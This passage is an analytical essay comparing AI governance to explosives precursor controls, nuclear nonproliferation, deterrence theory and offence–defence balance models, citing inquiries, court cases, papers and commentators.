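The authorities did receive one clue. Norway's police security service, PST, later reviewed its part in Global Shield, an international project in which customs officers monitored shipments of precursors. In December 2010 Norwegian customs told PST about a man who had imported one of these chemicals from a Polish firm, and attached a list of 41 people who had paid the same firm that year. The list included Breivik but did not show what anyone had bought. PST looked up the importer but not the 41 others. Doing so would probably have achieved little, because PST found nothing when it searched its intelligence register for Breivik on the day of the attack.

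People who examined the case disagreed about whether this was a missed chance. A confidential American customs report, described in newsinenglish.no's *Attacks could have been prevented* (2011), suggested that better coordination between Norwegian police and customs could have prevented the attacks. The 22 July Commission's *Introduction with conclusions*, from Norway's official inquiry, found that PST could have become aware of Breivik by working better, but found no grounds for saying that PST could and should have averted the attacks. The commission did conclude that the authorities could have prevented the bombing by carrying out physical security measures they had already adopted.

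The 2019 regulation might not have stopped Breivik either. It rightly counts part-time farmers as professional users, however little land they have, because small farmers need fertiliser too. A seller would have asked for his identification, line of business and intended use, and Breivik had set up a farm so that he could answer such questions. Such checks work best against people who are impulsive or badly prepared. They also leave a record that investigators can combine with other information, but in this case there was none. PST pointed out that a systematic search for lone terrorists would put many innocent people under unjustified surveillance.

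### Why the law treats instructions differently

Within hours of the Oklahoma City bombing, someone posted a recipe for a similar bomb on the internet. The Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003) recounts that Senator Dianne Feinstein responded by proposing a ban on teaching people to make explosives for criminal purposes, but worries about free speech helped to delay it for four years. A Justice Department study in 1997 found that anybody could get detailed instructions from reference books, underground publishers or the internet, and that criminals had apparently used them. It also advised that the First Amendment would rule out an indiscriminate ban, because the government can rarely punish people for publishing truthful information they obtained lawfully.

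The resulting law, section 842(p) of Title 18, dates from 1999 and carries up to 20 years in prison. It prohibits teaching bomb-making or distributing information about it with the intent that someone use it in a federal crime of violence. It also prohibits giving it to somebody while knowing that the recipient plans such a crime. The *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss Indictment* let stand a 2006 charge that a man named Coronado had taught others to make a destructive device so that they could commit arson. A publisher who sells a chemistry manual to strangers without such intent or knowledge commits no offence under this section.

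A company that releases an AI model resembles that publisher because it usually doesn't want its customers to build bombs and doesn't know which of them will try. Section 842(p) therefore gives little support for punishing a company merely for releasing a model that can explain explosives. The comparison is weaker once someone starts using the model. A book cannot answer questions or work out why a reader's attempt failed, but a model may be able to, which makes it more like a private tutor. A human tutor who kept helping after a pupil revealed a plan to bomb somebody would be breaking the law. The developer of a closed model can look for such conversations and stop them, but no third party sees the conversations someone has with a downloaded model.

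Bomb instructions are also less risky to publish freely because a reader still has to obtain the materials and do dangerous work without attracting attention. In computer crime, an AI agent may carry out the attack as well as explain it, so controlling materials while leaving information free offers less protection.

### Looking for AI's precursor

Precursors are useful to the police because a bomber needs them and has to get them from somebody who may ask questions. Making a bomb also uses them up, so a second bomb requires another purchase that someone may notice. For AI, computing chips, identity checks and the physical materials that a misuser would still need each offer some of these advantages.

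Chips are the most obvious AI counterpart to explosive ingredients, since training a leading model takes thousands of specialised ones and few companies can make them. A government could regulate the largest collections of chips and leave ordinary computers alone, much as the European concentration limits allow weak household products to stay on sale. But this would control the people who build models, and most people who misuse a model will never build one. Running a finished model takes far less computing than training it. Chips also last for years, and people can use the same chip for weather forecasting or fraud.

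Rented computing resembles an explosives precursor more than chips do. A customer who rents by the hour has to keep coming back, so the company can ask for identification, keep records and question an unusually large order. These checks could help a government find out who is training a powerful model, but they would do much less to catch someone who runs a small one at home.

Identity checks on users of closed models would be the closest equivalent to the European system. Everyone could use the ordinary version, and people with a proven need could apply for more dangerous abilities. An AI developer could also see more than a chemical seller does. Breivik's supplier could not see what happened on the farm, but a developer can notice when a supposed security consultant starts looking for a way into the computer systems of a hospital that is not a client.

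The weaknesses of the European system would carry over to AI too. A criminal can set up a plausible consultancy as easily as a plausible farm, and honest consultants ask many of the questions a criminal would. The National Academies committee warned that sellers struggle to track someone who buys from several shops, and a misuser could divide a task among several AI companies. The European Union accepts that collecting data on chemical buyers interferes with their right to privacy. Monitoring AI users would be more intrusive, because people tell AI models far more about themselves than they tell a fertiliser dealer.

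A physical weapon made with AI's help may still need the same precursors as before, and a seller can refuse a suspicious order without knowing whether the buyer learned chemistry from a book or a model. Material controls are therefore worth strengthening however open AI becomes, and Zuckerberg proposes relying on them for biology instead of controlling knowledge. AI could still weaken these controls by helping someone find a substitute for a controlled chemical, which is how bombers have defeated them before. The European Commission can quickly add chemicals to the reporting list, but only after it learns that criminals are using them. Material controls also cannot prevent fraud or computer intrusion, which need no special materials.

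Precursor control works over time because building a bomb consumes the chemicals, so bomb-makers have to keep obtaining more. The Afghan insurgents, for example, needed a steady flow of smuggled fertiliser. If regulators discover that a chemical is more dangerous than they thought, they can restrict future sales and wait for people to use up their stocks. This doesn't work for an open-weight model, because using the model leaves it intact. A criminal group needs only one copy of the weights, which it can run a million times without going back to the supplier. Anyone who has the model can also make perfect copies for other people, so one buyer who passes every check can supply thousands who would fail.

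Downloaded models become somewhat less useful to criminals as defenders fix the weaknesses the models can find. Criminals will then want newer models, so each release gives the developer, or a regulator, another chance to decide what to make available. Unlike a chemical dealer, who can decide about each customer separately, anyone who publishes a model's weights makes a single decision for everyone who will ever have a copy.

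## Nuclear weapons and the case for withholding a technology

Explosives law screens buyers because many of them have legitimate reasons to buy. No country lets a citizen get a nuclear weapon by passing a background check or proving a need, and hardly anyone considers this unfair to the great majority who would never set one off.

The case for the ban holds even if very few people are dangerous. If each of the 8.3 billion people on Earth owned a warhead and only one in ten million used it, there would be about 830 explosions, each big enough to destroy the centre of a city. An armed bystander can sometimes stop a gunman, but owning a warhead doesn't stop somebody else's from exploding. Owners would also gain little. Through its Plowshare programme, the United States spent years testing nuclear explosives for jobs such as digging harbours and releasing natural gas, but it gave up in the 1970s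 without finding a commercial use.

The case for withholding nuclear weapons would hold even if they had large benefits. If warheads could also heat homes for free, that would not make up for 830 ruined cities. The general argument is that a technology can be so destructive, and so hard to defend against, that no gain from giving everyone access could justify the risk. A complete ban is then proportionate, because any weaker rule would still give access to some of the few dangerous owners.

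This argument extends to AI only if some AI system would let one person do harm on that scale and nobody could block it. Even then, the ban might not have to cover much. Governments keep nuclear weapons from the public, but hospitals use radioactive isotopes and about 30 countries run nuclear power stations.

### Nuclear comparisons in AI policy

The most common proposal is an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) notes that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has proposed one. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has also suggested an AI version of the agency that regulates American nuclear power plants. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind pointed to the IAEA as a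 guide when an interviewer asked him about ending up like Robert Oppenheimer, who led the design of the atomic bomb.

These proposals borrow more from the supervision of civil nuclear power than from the ban on private warheads. The IAEA both checks for weapons and promotes peaceful nuclear technology. Someone could support a similar agency for AI and still want millions of people to use AI every day.

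Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, opposed selling advanced chips to China in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. Supporters of the sales say that America wins if the world runs on American technology. Amodei replied that this was "like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and then bragging" that Boeing had made the missile casings. The same month, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he called the decision to allow the sales "crazy", according to Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026).

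Selling chips to China is more like selling North Korea centrifuges, which enrich uranium for both power stations and bombs, than selling it a weapon. Selling centrifuges would still alarm most people. Amodei's case rests mainly on timing. He thinks China is several years behind in making the best chips in quantity, and that those years will probably determine who builds AI powerful enough to dominate other countries. This is a reason to keep chips from a rival government. It doesn't directly support keeping a finished model from the public, and Anthropic sells access to its models.

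Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, work out the comparison in most detail. They treat hostile states and terrorists differently. A state has cities and data centres to lose, so its rivals can influence its intentions with threats. Terrorists are less predictable, so governments have to limit what they can do. The paper proposes three ways to do this:

- Compute security means knowing where advanced chips are and keeping them from smugglers. The stated goal is "to treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium".
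- Information security means protecting the weights of the most capable models from theft.
- AI security means building safeguards into models and services so that they detect and refuse malicious requests.

Proposals for controlling chips would require sellers to have a licence identifying each chip and its recipient, and officials would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there. A chip can also calculate its position to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by timing signals from several landmarks, which is usually enough to tell which country it is in. It could then shut down if it had been smuggled abroad, or if it failed to receive regular permission to keep running. Uranium cannot be made to do either, so chips would be easier to control in this respect.

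### Why nuclear control has worked as far as it has

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Only nine have them today, mainly because the ingredients are very hard to make.

A nuclear bomb needs fissile material, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction. About 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the fissile kind. Most power stations use fuel with 3 to 5 percent, and bomb-makers want about 90 percent. The two main kinds of uranium are almost identical chemically and differ in mass by about 1 percent, so engineers separate them by spinning uranium gas through thousands of centrifuges. Plutonium, the alternative, requires a reactor and a plant to extract it from intensely radioactive spent fuel. Intelligence agencies can look for such plants, and inspectors can wipe surfaces with a cloth and test it for traces of the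 material. More than four-fifths of the Manhattan Project's money went into producing fissile material, while about 4 percent went to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs.

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in 1970, is a bargain based on this chokepoint. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and agree to IAEA inspections of their nuclear material in return for access to civil nuclear technology. The five states that had tested a weapon before 1967 could keep their arsenals but promised to negotiate towards disarmament. Almost every country has joined. India, Israel and Pakistan never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

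In 1946 the United States had proposed a more ambitious scheme, the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled the raw materials and run all dangerous nuclear activities. According to one of the studies that Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to lock in American superiority. The same study argues that the later treaty became possible only when both superpowers could destroy each other and saw that they would both benefit from stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. If that is right, China would be unlikely to accept an AI agreement that froze an American lead.

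The treaty system has also failed to stop some countries from pursuing a bomb. India, which had not joined the treaty, exploded a device in 1974 using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Iraq, which had joined, hid a weapons programme from inspectors who mostly visited the sites it had declared. Supplier countries responded to India's test by coordinating their export rules, and the IAEA sought wider powers after Iraq. The controls have mostly made a bomb slower and more expensive to build, and harder to hide. That may only delay a determined government, but it has so far been enough to keep private groups from building one.

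### Why secret designs were not the main barrier

In 1964 the nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began the Nth Country Experiment to test how much protection comes from keeping the design of a bomb secret. The name referred to the unknown next country to build one. The laboratory hired physicists with recent doctorates and no experience working on weapons, and asked them to design a bomb from public sources. To learn how a test would turn out, the physicists described it in writing, and experts sent back a calculated result.

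The physicists considered the simple design used at Hiroshima, in which a gun fires one piece of uranium into another, but rejected it as too easy. They chose the harder plutonium design, which uses precisely shaped explosives to crush a core. By 1967, after about three person-years of work, they had a design that the laboratory's experts judged would work and produce an explosion comparable to Hiroshima's.

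Nobody built the device that three physicists designed in the Nth Country Experiment. A real team would have had to machine plutonium, make the explosives work together and learn from failures without experts to call on. But the result does show that, even in the 1960s, a competent government could not count on its rivals' ignorance of weapon design. The main thing the physicists lacked was fissile material, and producing it took most of the Manhattan Project's budget.

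A 1979 court case raised the same issue for the hydrogen bomb. *The Progressive*, a small Wisconsin magazine, planned to publish an article by the journalist Howard Morland explaining how the weapon works. Morland had pieced it together from public documents, interviews and tours of weapons plants. The government sued under a law that treats information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. Judge Robert Warren doubted that the article would let somebody build a hydrogen bomb at home, but thought it might help a medium-sized country build one sooner. He blocked publication because wrongly allowing it could lead to nuclear war, which he considered worse than wrongly restricting speech.

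The order blocking the article in *The Progressive* lasted about six months. Other people worked out much of the same information, and researchers found weapons reports that the government had declassified by mistake and left on a public library shelf. In September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had reached similar conclusions. The government dropped the case the next day, and the magazine published the article in November. India and North Korea are the only countries that have since claimed to test a hydrogen bomb for the first time. Both already had the fissile material for the atomic bomb that sets off a hydrogen bomb.

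Libya is a third case. It bought centrifuge parts and the plans for a working bomb from a smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. It never produced enough enriched uranium to use the plans, and it gave up its programme in 2003.

Secrecy did have some value, since Soviet spies inside the Manhattan Project saved their country time. In Hatz's review, the philosopher Toby Ord concludes that AI secrets would leak at a similar rate even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, so rival teams would stay close behind the leader. Another study in the review finds that the physicist Leo Szilard had limited or ambiguous success when he tried to persuade colleagues to keep their fission research secret before anyone had a bomb.

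People often take this history to mean that publishing information is safe if the material is scarce. Whether that holds for AI depends on the kind of information.

| Part of a nuclear programme | Closest AI counterpart | What someone who obtains it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Bomb design | Research papers and training methods | Chips, data and skilled staff |
| Centrifuges | Advanced chips | Time, electricity and know-how |
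| Enriched uranium | Trained weights | For weights, a computer that can run them |

Publishing a research paper is like publishing Morland's article, because most readers can't do much with it, but publishing weights is more like handing out enriched uranium, since somebody else has already done the expensive work. If thieves could copy uranium as easily as weights, one theft would have defeated the whole system, and the world would resemble the "easy nukes" scenario that the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines. This is why Hendrycks and colleagues want to guard weights as well as chips. It is uncertain whether this would work, since export controls on software and data have historically done far worse than controls on physical goods, as Sherman (2026) points out in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*.

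### What the critics dispute

Klyman and Piliero list ten similarities and ten differences between AI and nuclear weapons in a table. Both technologies pose catastrophic risks, have peaceful and violent uses, and have set off races between great powers. Unlike nuclear weapons, AI is general-purpose and keeps getting cheaper, private companies lead its development, and people can often download it. The even count matters less than the fact that most of the similarities concern why somebody might want control, while many of the differences concern whether control would work.

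The difference they stress most is that nuclear technology has a line between peaceful and military use. A country can run a power station on low-enriched fuel without making bomb material, and the United States has agreements with nearly 50 countries that rely on this distinction. AI has no separate peaceful mode, since a system that helps chemists find drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. They slightly overstate the contrast, because the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel and bomb material, which is why Iran's enrichment programme caused so much conflict, and France extracts plutonium for civilian fuel. But inspectors can measure how enriched uranium is, and nobody has an equally simple way to measure a model's intended use.

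Klyman and Piliero therefore prefer agreements about behaviour to withholding the technology. Their examples include the promise that Presidents Obama and Xi made in 2015 not to steal commercial secrets by hacking, and the Soviet–American agreement to avoid dangerous manoeuvres at sea. Such agreements could restrain governments that want something from each other, but they would not restrain a criminal with a downloaded model, who is not a party to them.

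Horowitz and Kahn argue that AI has no ingredient that a few countries can deny to everyone else. They describe the treaty system as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that outsiders cannot get elsewhere. Chips come closest, because one Taiwanese company makes most of the advanced ones using machines from one Dutch company. But smugglers have moved large numbers of Nvidia chips into China, Chinese firms may learn to make their own, and better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips. Export controls can therefore delay the spread of AI but cannot stop it permanently.

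Horowitz and Kahn also point out that a country gets most of the power of nuclear weapons as soon as it has one. Even a crude, outdated bomb changes how other states treat its owner, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. They count this difference against the nuclear approach, but it also makes delay more valuable for AI. If an AI model three years behind is much less useful, holding a country back by three years achieves quite a lot, whereas the same delay achieves little against a country that needs only one old bomb. Amodei's argument about chips depends on this kind of delay.

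Another criticism accepts the comparison but concerns who should control the technology. In early 2026 the US Department of War declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company would not lift its limits on using its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. In *AI's Oppenheimer Moment*, Erik Torenberg (2026) imagines Oppenheimer as the head of a private company who tells President Truman in 1945 that it has two atomic bombs ready. Truman wants to buy both, but the company will sell them only with a switch that disarms them over cities, and it keeps an unrestricted arsenal for itself. Torenberg thinks that if Anthropic's own comparison is right, the company is putting the government in this position. He also thinks that anyone who objects to government control must explain why somebody else deserves the power.

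In 2024 a cofounder of Andreessen Horowitz, where Torenberg works, mocked the nuclear comparison by saying that it implied nationalising OpenAI. Two years later Torenberg treated government control as a serious answer. The argument exposes a weakness in Anthropic's position, since no government would leave warheads to a private firm's judgement. But it concerns who commands military AI, and a government that controlled every military use could still let the public have models for work and study.

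The analyst Ben Thompson wrote that if a private company developed nuclear weapons, the United States would have an incentive to destroy the company. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The most important question nobody’s asking about AI* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel replies that a bomb does one thing, while AI is more like industrialisation, which transformed every part of the economy. Factories eventually made chemical weapons and bombers possible, and free societies responded by banning or regulating particular weapons rather than letting the state seize any factory it liked. Patel would likewise outlaw destructive uses of AI, such as cyberattacks, and limit the government's own use of it.

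Patel's other reason is that several companies can build advanced AI, so the government can buy from another one. He concedes that if only one company could build overwhelming military power, that power should not stay in private hands. He also worries that regulators would use vague terms such as "catastrophic risk" to punish models that criticise the government or refuse to help it.

The comparison with industrialisation makes a blanket ban on AI look excessive, but it is a weaker guide to the most dangerous abilities. Large-scale production of chemical weapons takes a factory, workers and supplies, so a government has several chances to notice. If one person with a model could do comparable harm from home, a law against the final act might apply only after the damage was done. Patel's approach works for abilities whose misuse is survivable and traceable, but he gives less reason to rely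 on it for the rest.

Another criticism, made in a 2026 *Foreign Affairs* article quoted in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026), is that nuclear history contains nothing comparable to releasing a powerful capability that the public can use and improve. Governments have tested bombs, used them and shared them with allies, but have never released one to the public. Nuclear history therefore provides no evidence that an open release would end well or badly.

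Gibbons also compares the heads of leading AI companies to an American president, who can order a nuclear launch alone, because they decide individually whether to release models that could eventually hurt millions. A released model does its harm later than a nuclear launch and less directly, through users the company has never met, but Gibbons still finds the comparison useful as a warning about giving so much responsibility to one person. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to launch first, and a comparable reform for AI would have outsiders review a company's decision to release a dangerous model. The case for that reform doesn't depend on AI resembling nuclear weapons in any other way.

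*Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, argues that AI is more like nuclear winter, the long cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause, than like the nuclear explosions themselves. If AI does its damage by slowly disrupting institutions, governments may have no single capability to withhold. The podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) draws the lesson that countries should govern AI at home before they attempt international agreements. American nuclear history fits this order, since Congress put the technology under a civilian commission in 1946, 22 years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature.

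### Scale of harm and mechanism

Defenders can accept nearly all these differences and reply that they mean AI could kill on a similar scale to a bomb, not that it works like one. Several leading AI scientists signed a one-sentence statement in 2023 that put the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. Pandemics and nuclear war have almost no mechanism in common, so the statement makes sense only as a claim about how bad the result could be. In *Foreign Policy*, Chakravorti (2026) also compares AI to nuclear weapons instead of the Industrial Revolution, because of the risks to whole societies and the need for countries to coordinate.

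Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, offered a narrower defence to the journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *What Is Anthropic Thinking?*. Clark compared AI to a factory that can make cars, scooters and nuclear weapons at once. He argued that society should release most of the products and hold back the few that resemble weapons. Anthropic worked with the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons to test what its models understood about them, and used the results to keep that knowledge out of its products. Clark wants similar work on biology, where some abilities are too dangerous for general release but valuable to researchers.

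Thompson pressed Clark on why the comparison, if it justifies export controls and warnings about extinction, doesn't also justify taking AI away from private companies. Clark answered that only the state should control some things, such as nuclear weapons, and that a company's job is to find the parts of its technology that belong in that category and remove them with the government's help. This approach fits the nuclear precedent better than a total ban or free release, because governments let private firms build reactors. But it depends on being able to separate the dangerous abilities from the rest. A developer can try to do this in a closed model by having it refuse requests, but anyone with the weights can undo this cheaply, as Klyman and Piliero note.

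The reply about scale succeeds against critics who only list mechanical differences, since a government might reasonably withhold both a poison and a bomb even though they work differently. But the size of the possible harm doesn't determine which controls would work, so it cannot by itself justify copying the IAEA or treating chips like uranium. The scale of AI's possible harm is also in dispute. Every nuclear weapon is devastating, as Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed, but most AI models couldn't kill a thousand people however their owners used them. The comparison therefore has to be made model by model, with evidence that a particular model gives its users the ability to cause harm on a nuclear scale. Where such evidence exists, the case for withholding the model is as strong as the case against private warheads, and the benefits of its other uses are a reason to offer those uses separately.

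### Would more nuclear states bring peace?

Some scholars have argued that nuclear weapons should spread. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz made the case in 1981 in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better*. Before nuclear weapons, leaders often started wars because they expected to win with bearable losses. A leader whose opponent has nuclear weapons can see that even a victory might mean losing several cities. The opponent doesn't need a large arsenal, because the attacker can never be sure of destroying every warhead first. Waltz thought that even brutal rulers want to survive, so new nuclear states would become cautious, as the old ones had. He favoured a slow spread, which would give each new owner and its neighbours time to adjust.

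This is the argument for arming citizens, applied to countries. Scott Sagan, another political scientist, answered it in a 1995 book he wrote with Waltz. Sagan accepted that a perfectly rational state might behave as Waltz expected, but pointed out that the weapons are controlled by military organisations, which follow routines, protect their own interests and make mistakes. Officers may favour attacking a rival before it finishes its first bomb. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. New nuclear states may also store their weapons where an enemy could destroy them, which tempts both sides to strike first in a crisis.

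Sagan had found alarming accidents even in the richest and most experienced nuclear state. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into the order to take off, and pilots started for aircraft carrying nuclear weapons before an officer stopped them. The Dwarkesh Podcast recounts a Soviet near miss in which Stanislav Petrov, an officer at an early-warning station, judged that a report of five incoming American missiles was false and broke protocol by not passing it on.

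Waltz and Sagan could both cite India and Pakistan as evidence. In 1999, a year after both countries tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani troops crossed into Indian-held territory near Kargil, and the two armies fought for about two months. Waltz could point out that the war stayed small. Sagan could reply that nuclear weapons had not prevented it and may have encouraged Pakistani commanders, who expected them to deter a full Indian response. Nuclear states have avoided nuclear war for eight decades, but nobody knows how much of this is due to deterrence and how much to people like Petrov.

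Even if Waltz was right, his argument was about governments. He assumed that the owners of nuclear weapons would be few, identifiable and vulnerable to retaliation, and none of these conditions would hold if anyone could obtain the weapons.

The number of owners matters because deterrence has to work on every owner, every year. Suppose each owner has a one-in-a-thousand chance of attacking in a given year, whatever the others do. With n owners, the chance of at least one attack that year is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. This is about 0.9 percent for nine owners and 63 percent for a thousand. With ten thousand, an attack is practically certain. The number of pairs that might misread each other's intentions also grows, from 36 among nine states to nearly half a million among a thousand owners.

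A threat to retaliate also requires knowing whom to hit. A missile launch usually reveals where it came from, but somebody who smuggles a bomb into a harbour might stay anonymous. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that attackers who use AI and expect to stay anonymous have more reason to strike.

Finally, deterrence requires an attacker with something to lose. Sam Winter-Levy explained in an interview with the career advice group 80,000 Hours that nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to hit back after a first attack. A surviving submarine could threaten a government's capital, army and population, but a terrorist who intends to die has no such assets. Retaliating against the country where the terrorist lived would mostly kill people who had nothing to do with the attack. This is why *Superintelligence Strategy* relies on threats between governments but proposes keeping dangerous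 AI from anyone who might not respond to them.

Deterrence is limited even between states. Winter-Levy notes that it has never ended coercion or the risk of war. Amodei writes that powerful AI might undermine deterrence by finding hidden submarines, manipulating the people who operate nuclear weapons or disabling the satellites that detect launches. A government might also use AI surveillance and propaganda to take control of another country so gradually that no single step would justify a nuclear response.

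Giving everyone a dangerous AI model would not recreate the balance between nuclear states. Wide access could still make people safer if AI let them block attacks or quickly repair the damage. Nuclear states have never been able to do either reliably, even with missile defences.

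## How attack and defence are compared and modelled

Nuclear attack is so much easier than nuclear defence that there is no need to measure the gap. For most other technologies the gap is smaller, and scholars of war have argued for decades about how to compare attack with defence. Much of the debate goes back to a 1978 article by the political scientist Robert Jervis. James Fearon, in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013), ranked it among the most influential articles in international relations.

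Jervis asked why countries that would rather be left alone still arm against each other and sometimes fight. When one of them raises an army for protection, its neighbours cannot be sure of its intentions, so they arm too, and all of them may end up less safe. This problem, which political scientists call the security dilemma, is worst when attacking is easier than defending, because a frightened country then protects itself best by striking first. When defending is easier, each country can fortify its own border without alarming its neighbours.

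Jervis compared attack with defence by asking how much a country must spend on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack, and how much a country gains by moving first. Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann later proposed treating the advantage of moving first as a separate subject. They defined the offence–defence balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If the defender's forces cost $1 million and the attacker needs forces costing $3 million to take the territory, the balance is 3 to 1.

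### Why scholars dispute the measurement

The ratio is less precise than it looks because scholars disagree about what belongs in it. Some count only weapons technology, while others add geography, military doctrine and nationalism. Doctrine can affect how much a weapon helps an attacker. Nazi Germany grouped its tanks into independent divisions that could move ahead of the infantry and surround the enemy. The same tanks would have helped an attacker less at the infantry's pace. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) therefore counts everything that affects an attacker's chances except the size of the two forces.

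Leaders have often misjudged the balance between attack and defence, usually by overestimating attack. In 1914 European governments did not foresee how far machine guns and barbed wire would favour the defender. Bressler and colleagues list other invasions that leaders expected to win quickly but that turned into years of attrition, from Japan's invasion of Korea in 1592 to Iraq's invasion of Iran in 1980. Those leaders were wrong even though they had professional armies to advise them and a great deal to lose, and anyone forecasting the effects of an AI model that the public has never used has less evidence to work from.

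The costs of computer attacks are even harder to estimate. Stuxnet was a program that the United States and Israel used to sabotage Iran's uranium centrifuges. One estimate was that the defender paid seven dollars for every dollar the attackers spent. Slayton (2017), in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, concludes that the operation probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran. Slayton argues that a proper measure of the balance must include what an operation is worth to each side, and that the balance depends heavily on how well organisations manage complicated technology. If so, a badly run company may seem to show that attackers have the advantage, even though better management would remove much of that advantage.

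Scholars have not settled whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that defenders do. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, add that one AI system can favour attackers in one use and defenders in another, so they argue that whether AI is offence-dominant depends on its use. They also treat society as a whole as the defender, which suits a dispute about public access better than the usual model of two rival states.

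### Easy attacks, frequent attacks and destructive attacks

Someone who calls a technology offence-dominant may mean that attacks are cheap compared with defence, that attacks will be frequent, or that they will do great damage. A technology can have one of these properties without the others. Nuclear attack is far cheaper than nuclear defence and would be hugely destructive, yet no nuclear state has attacked another with nuclear weapons. Fraudulent email is cheap and constant, but most of it does no harm. Fearon has even suggested that an advantage for attackers on land might discourage war, because it makes the outcome less certain and cautious leaders dislike risk.

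Bressler and colleagues built a mathematical model that separates these meanings. Two equal states choose how much to spend on arms and whether to attack. During peace, both must keep paying for arms, which they can neither consume nor invest. A war eliminates the loser, and the winner takes its territory and never needs to arm again. A state therefore gives up less by going to war when peace requires more spending on arms.

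When defence has a large advantage, both states stay at peace and spend little, which is the best result. As attacking becomes easier, each must spend more to deter the other, so both become poorer even though neither attacks. Beyond some point deterrence fails and they fight. The worst wars come when neither attack nor defence has much advantage, because army size then matters most and both sides put everything they can into their armies. If attacking becomes easier still, being the attacker matters more than having the larger army. States then spend less on arms, and wars end sooner. A graph of welfare against offensive advantage is therefore U-shaped, although welfare never gets as high under strong offence as it does under strong defence.

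Japan is one of the examples Bressler and colleagues give. From about 1467 to 1600 its warlords found it hard to conquer and hold large areas, and the country suffered more than a century of civil war. New weapons and better military organisation then let three successive leaders unify it, and a long peace followed. Bressler and colleagues don't recommend conquest, pointing out that states can get the same benefit with less harm by joining together voluntarily, and that many leaders who expected a quick victory were wrong.

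At the far end of the U, outcomes improve because the winner absorbs the loser, which ends the contest. Crime doesn't end that way: after one thief uses an AI model to empty a bank account, another can try the same bank the next day. Making attacks on the public easier therefore brings no such benefit, even if easier attacks between states might.

### What happens when both sides do more

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, showed that the balance between attack and defence can shift simply because both sides do more of what they were already doing, though people often treat it as a fixed property of a weapon or a period. This matters directly for AI because software that searches for weaknesses costs little to copy and lets both sides search much more.

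Their starting point is a contest success function, a formula that economists use to predict the result of a conflict from what each side puts into it:

expected success of the attack = F(A, D)

Here A is the attacker's investment and D is the defender's. Investment can mean money, fighting strength or the sacrifice each side makes. Success can mean the area captured, the number of weaknesses found, or just winning or losing.

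An analyst can use the function to measure the balance in two ways. The first is to fix a level of success and find the ratio of investments the attacker needs to reach it, which generalises Glaser and Kaufmann's definition. The second is to fix the ratio, for instance by assuming that both sides always invest equally, and find how well the attacker does. Either answer may change as the amounts grow. If $3 million spent on attack is just enough to overcome $1 million spent on defence, it doesn't follow that $6 million is just enough to overcome $2 million.

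An attacker can walk round a wall that covers half a border, so a wall that covers all of it is much more than twice as useful. Before the Second World War, France fortified part of its eastern frontier but did not extend the line along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany exploited the gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that France would have fared better if both countries had spent twice as much.

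They modelled an invasion to study this more exactly. The defender has to guard a front without knowing where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly. The attacker concentrates on a few points, but only a limited number of troops can fight usefully at each one. The defending troops have the advantage of cover, so the attacker must outnumber them locally to break through.

Their main example has ten possible points of attack and requires a local advantage of two to one. One unit is the largest force that can usefully fight at a single point, and each unit of defenders destroys two units of attackers. Putting equal armies into their formula gives these results:

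| Size of each army | Defenders at each point | Points attacked | Attackers who get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0 |

The two armies are equal in size in every row. When both are small, the defender can guard the front only thinly, so enlarging both armies helps the attacker, who has more troops to send against the weak points. Once the armies are large enough, the defender can guard the whole front and the attacker can't break through. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

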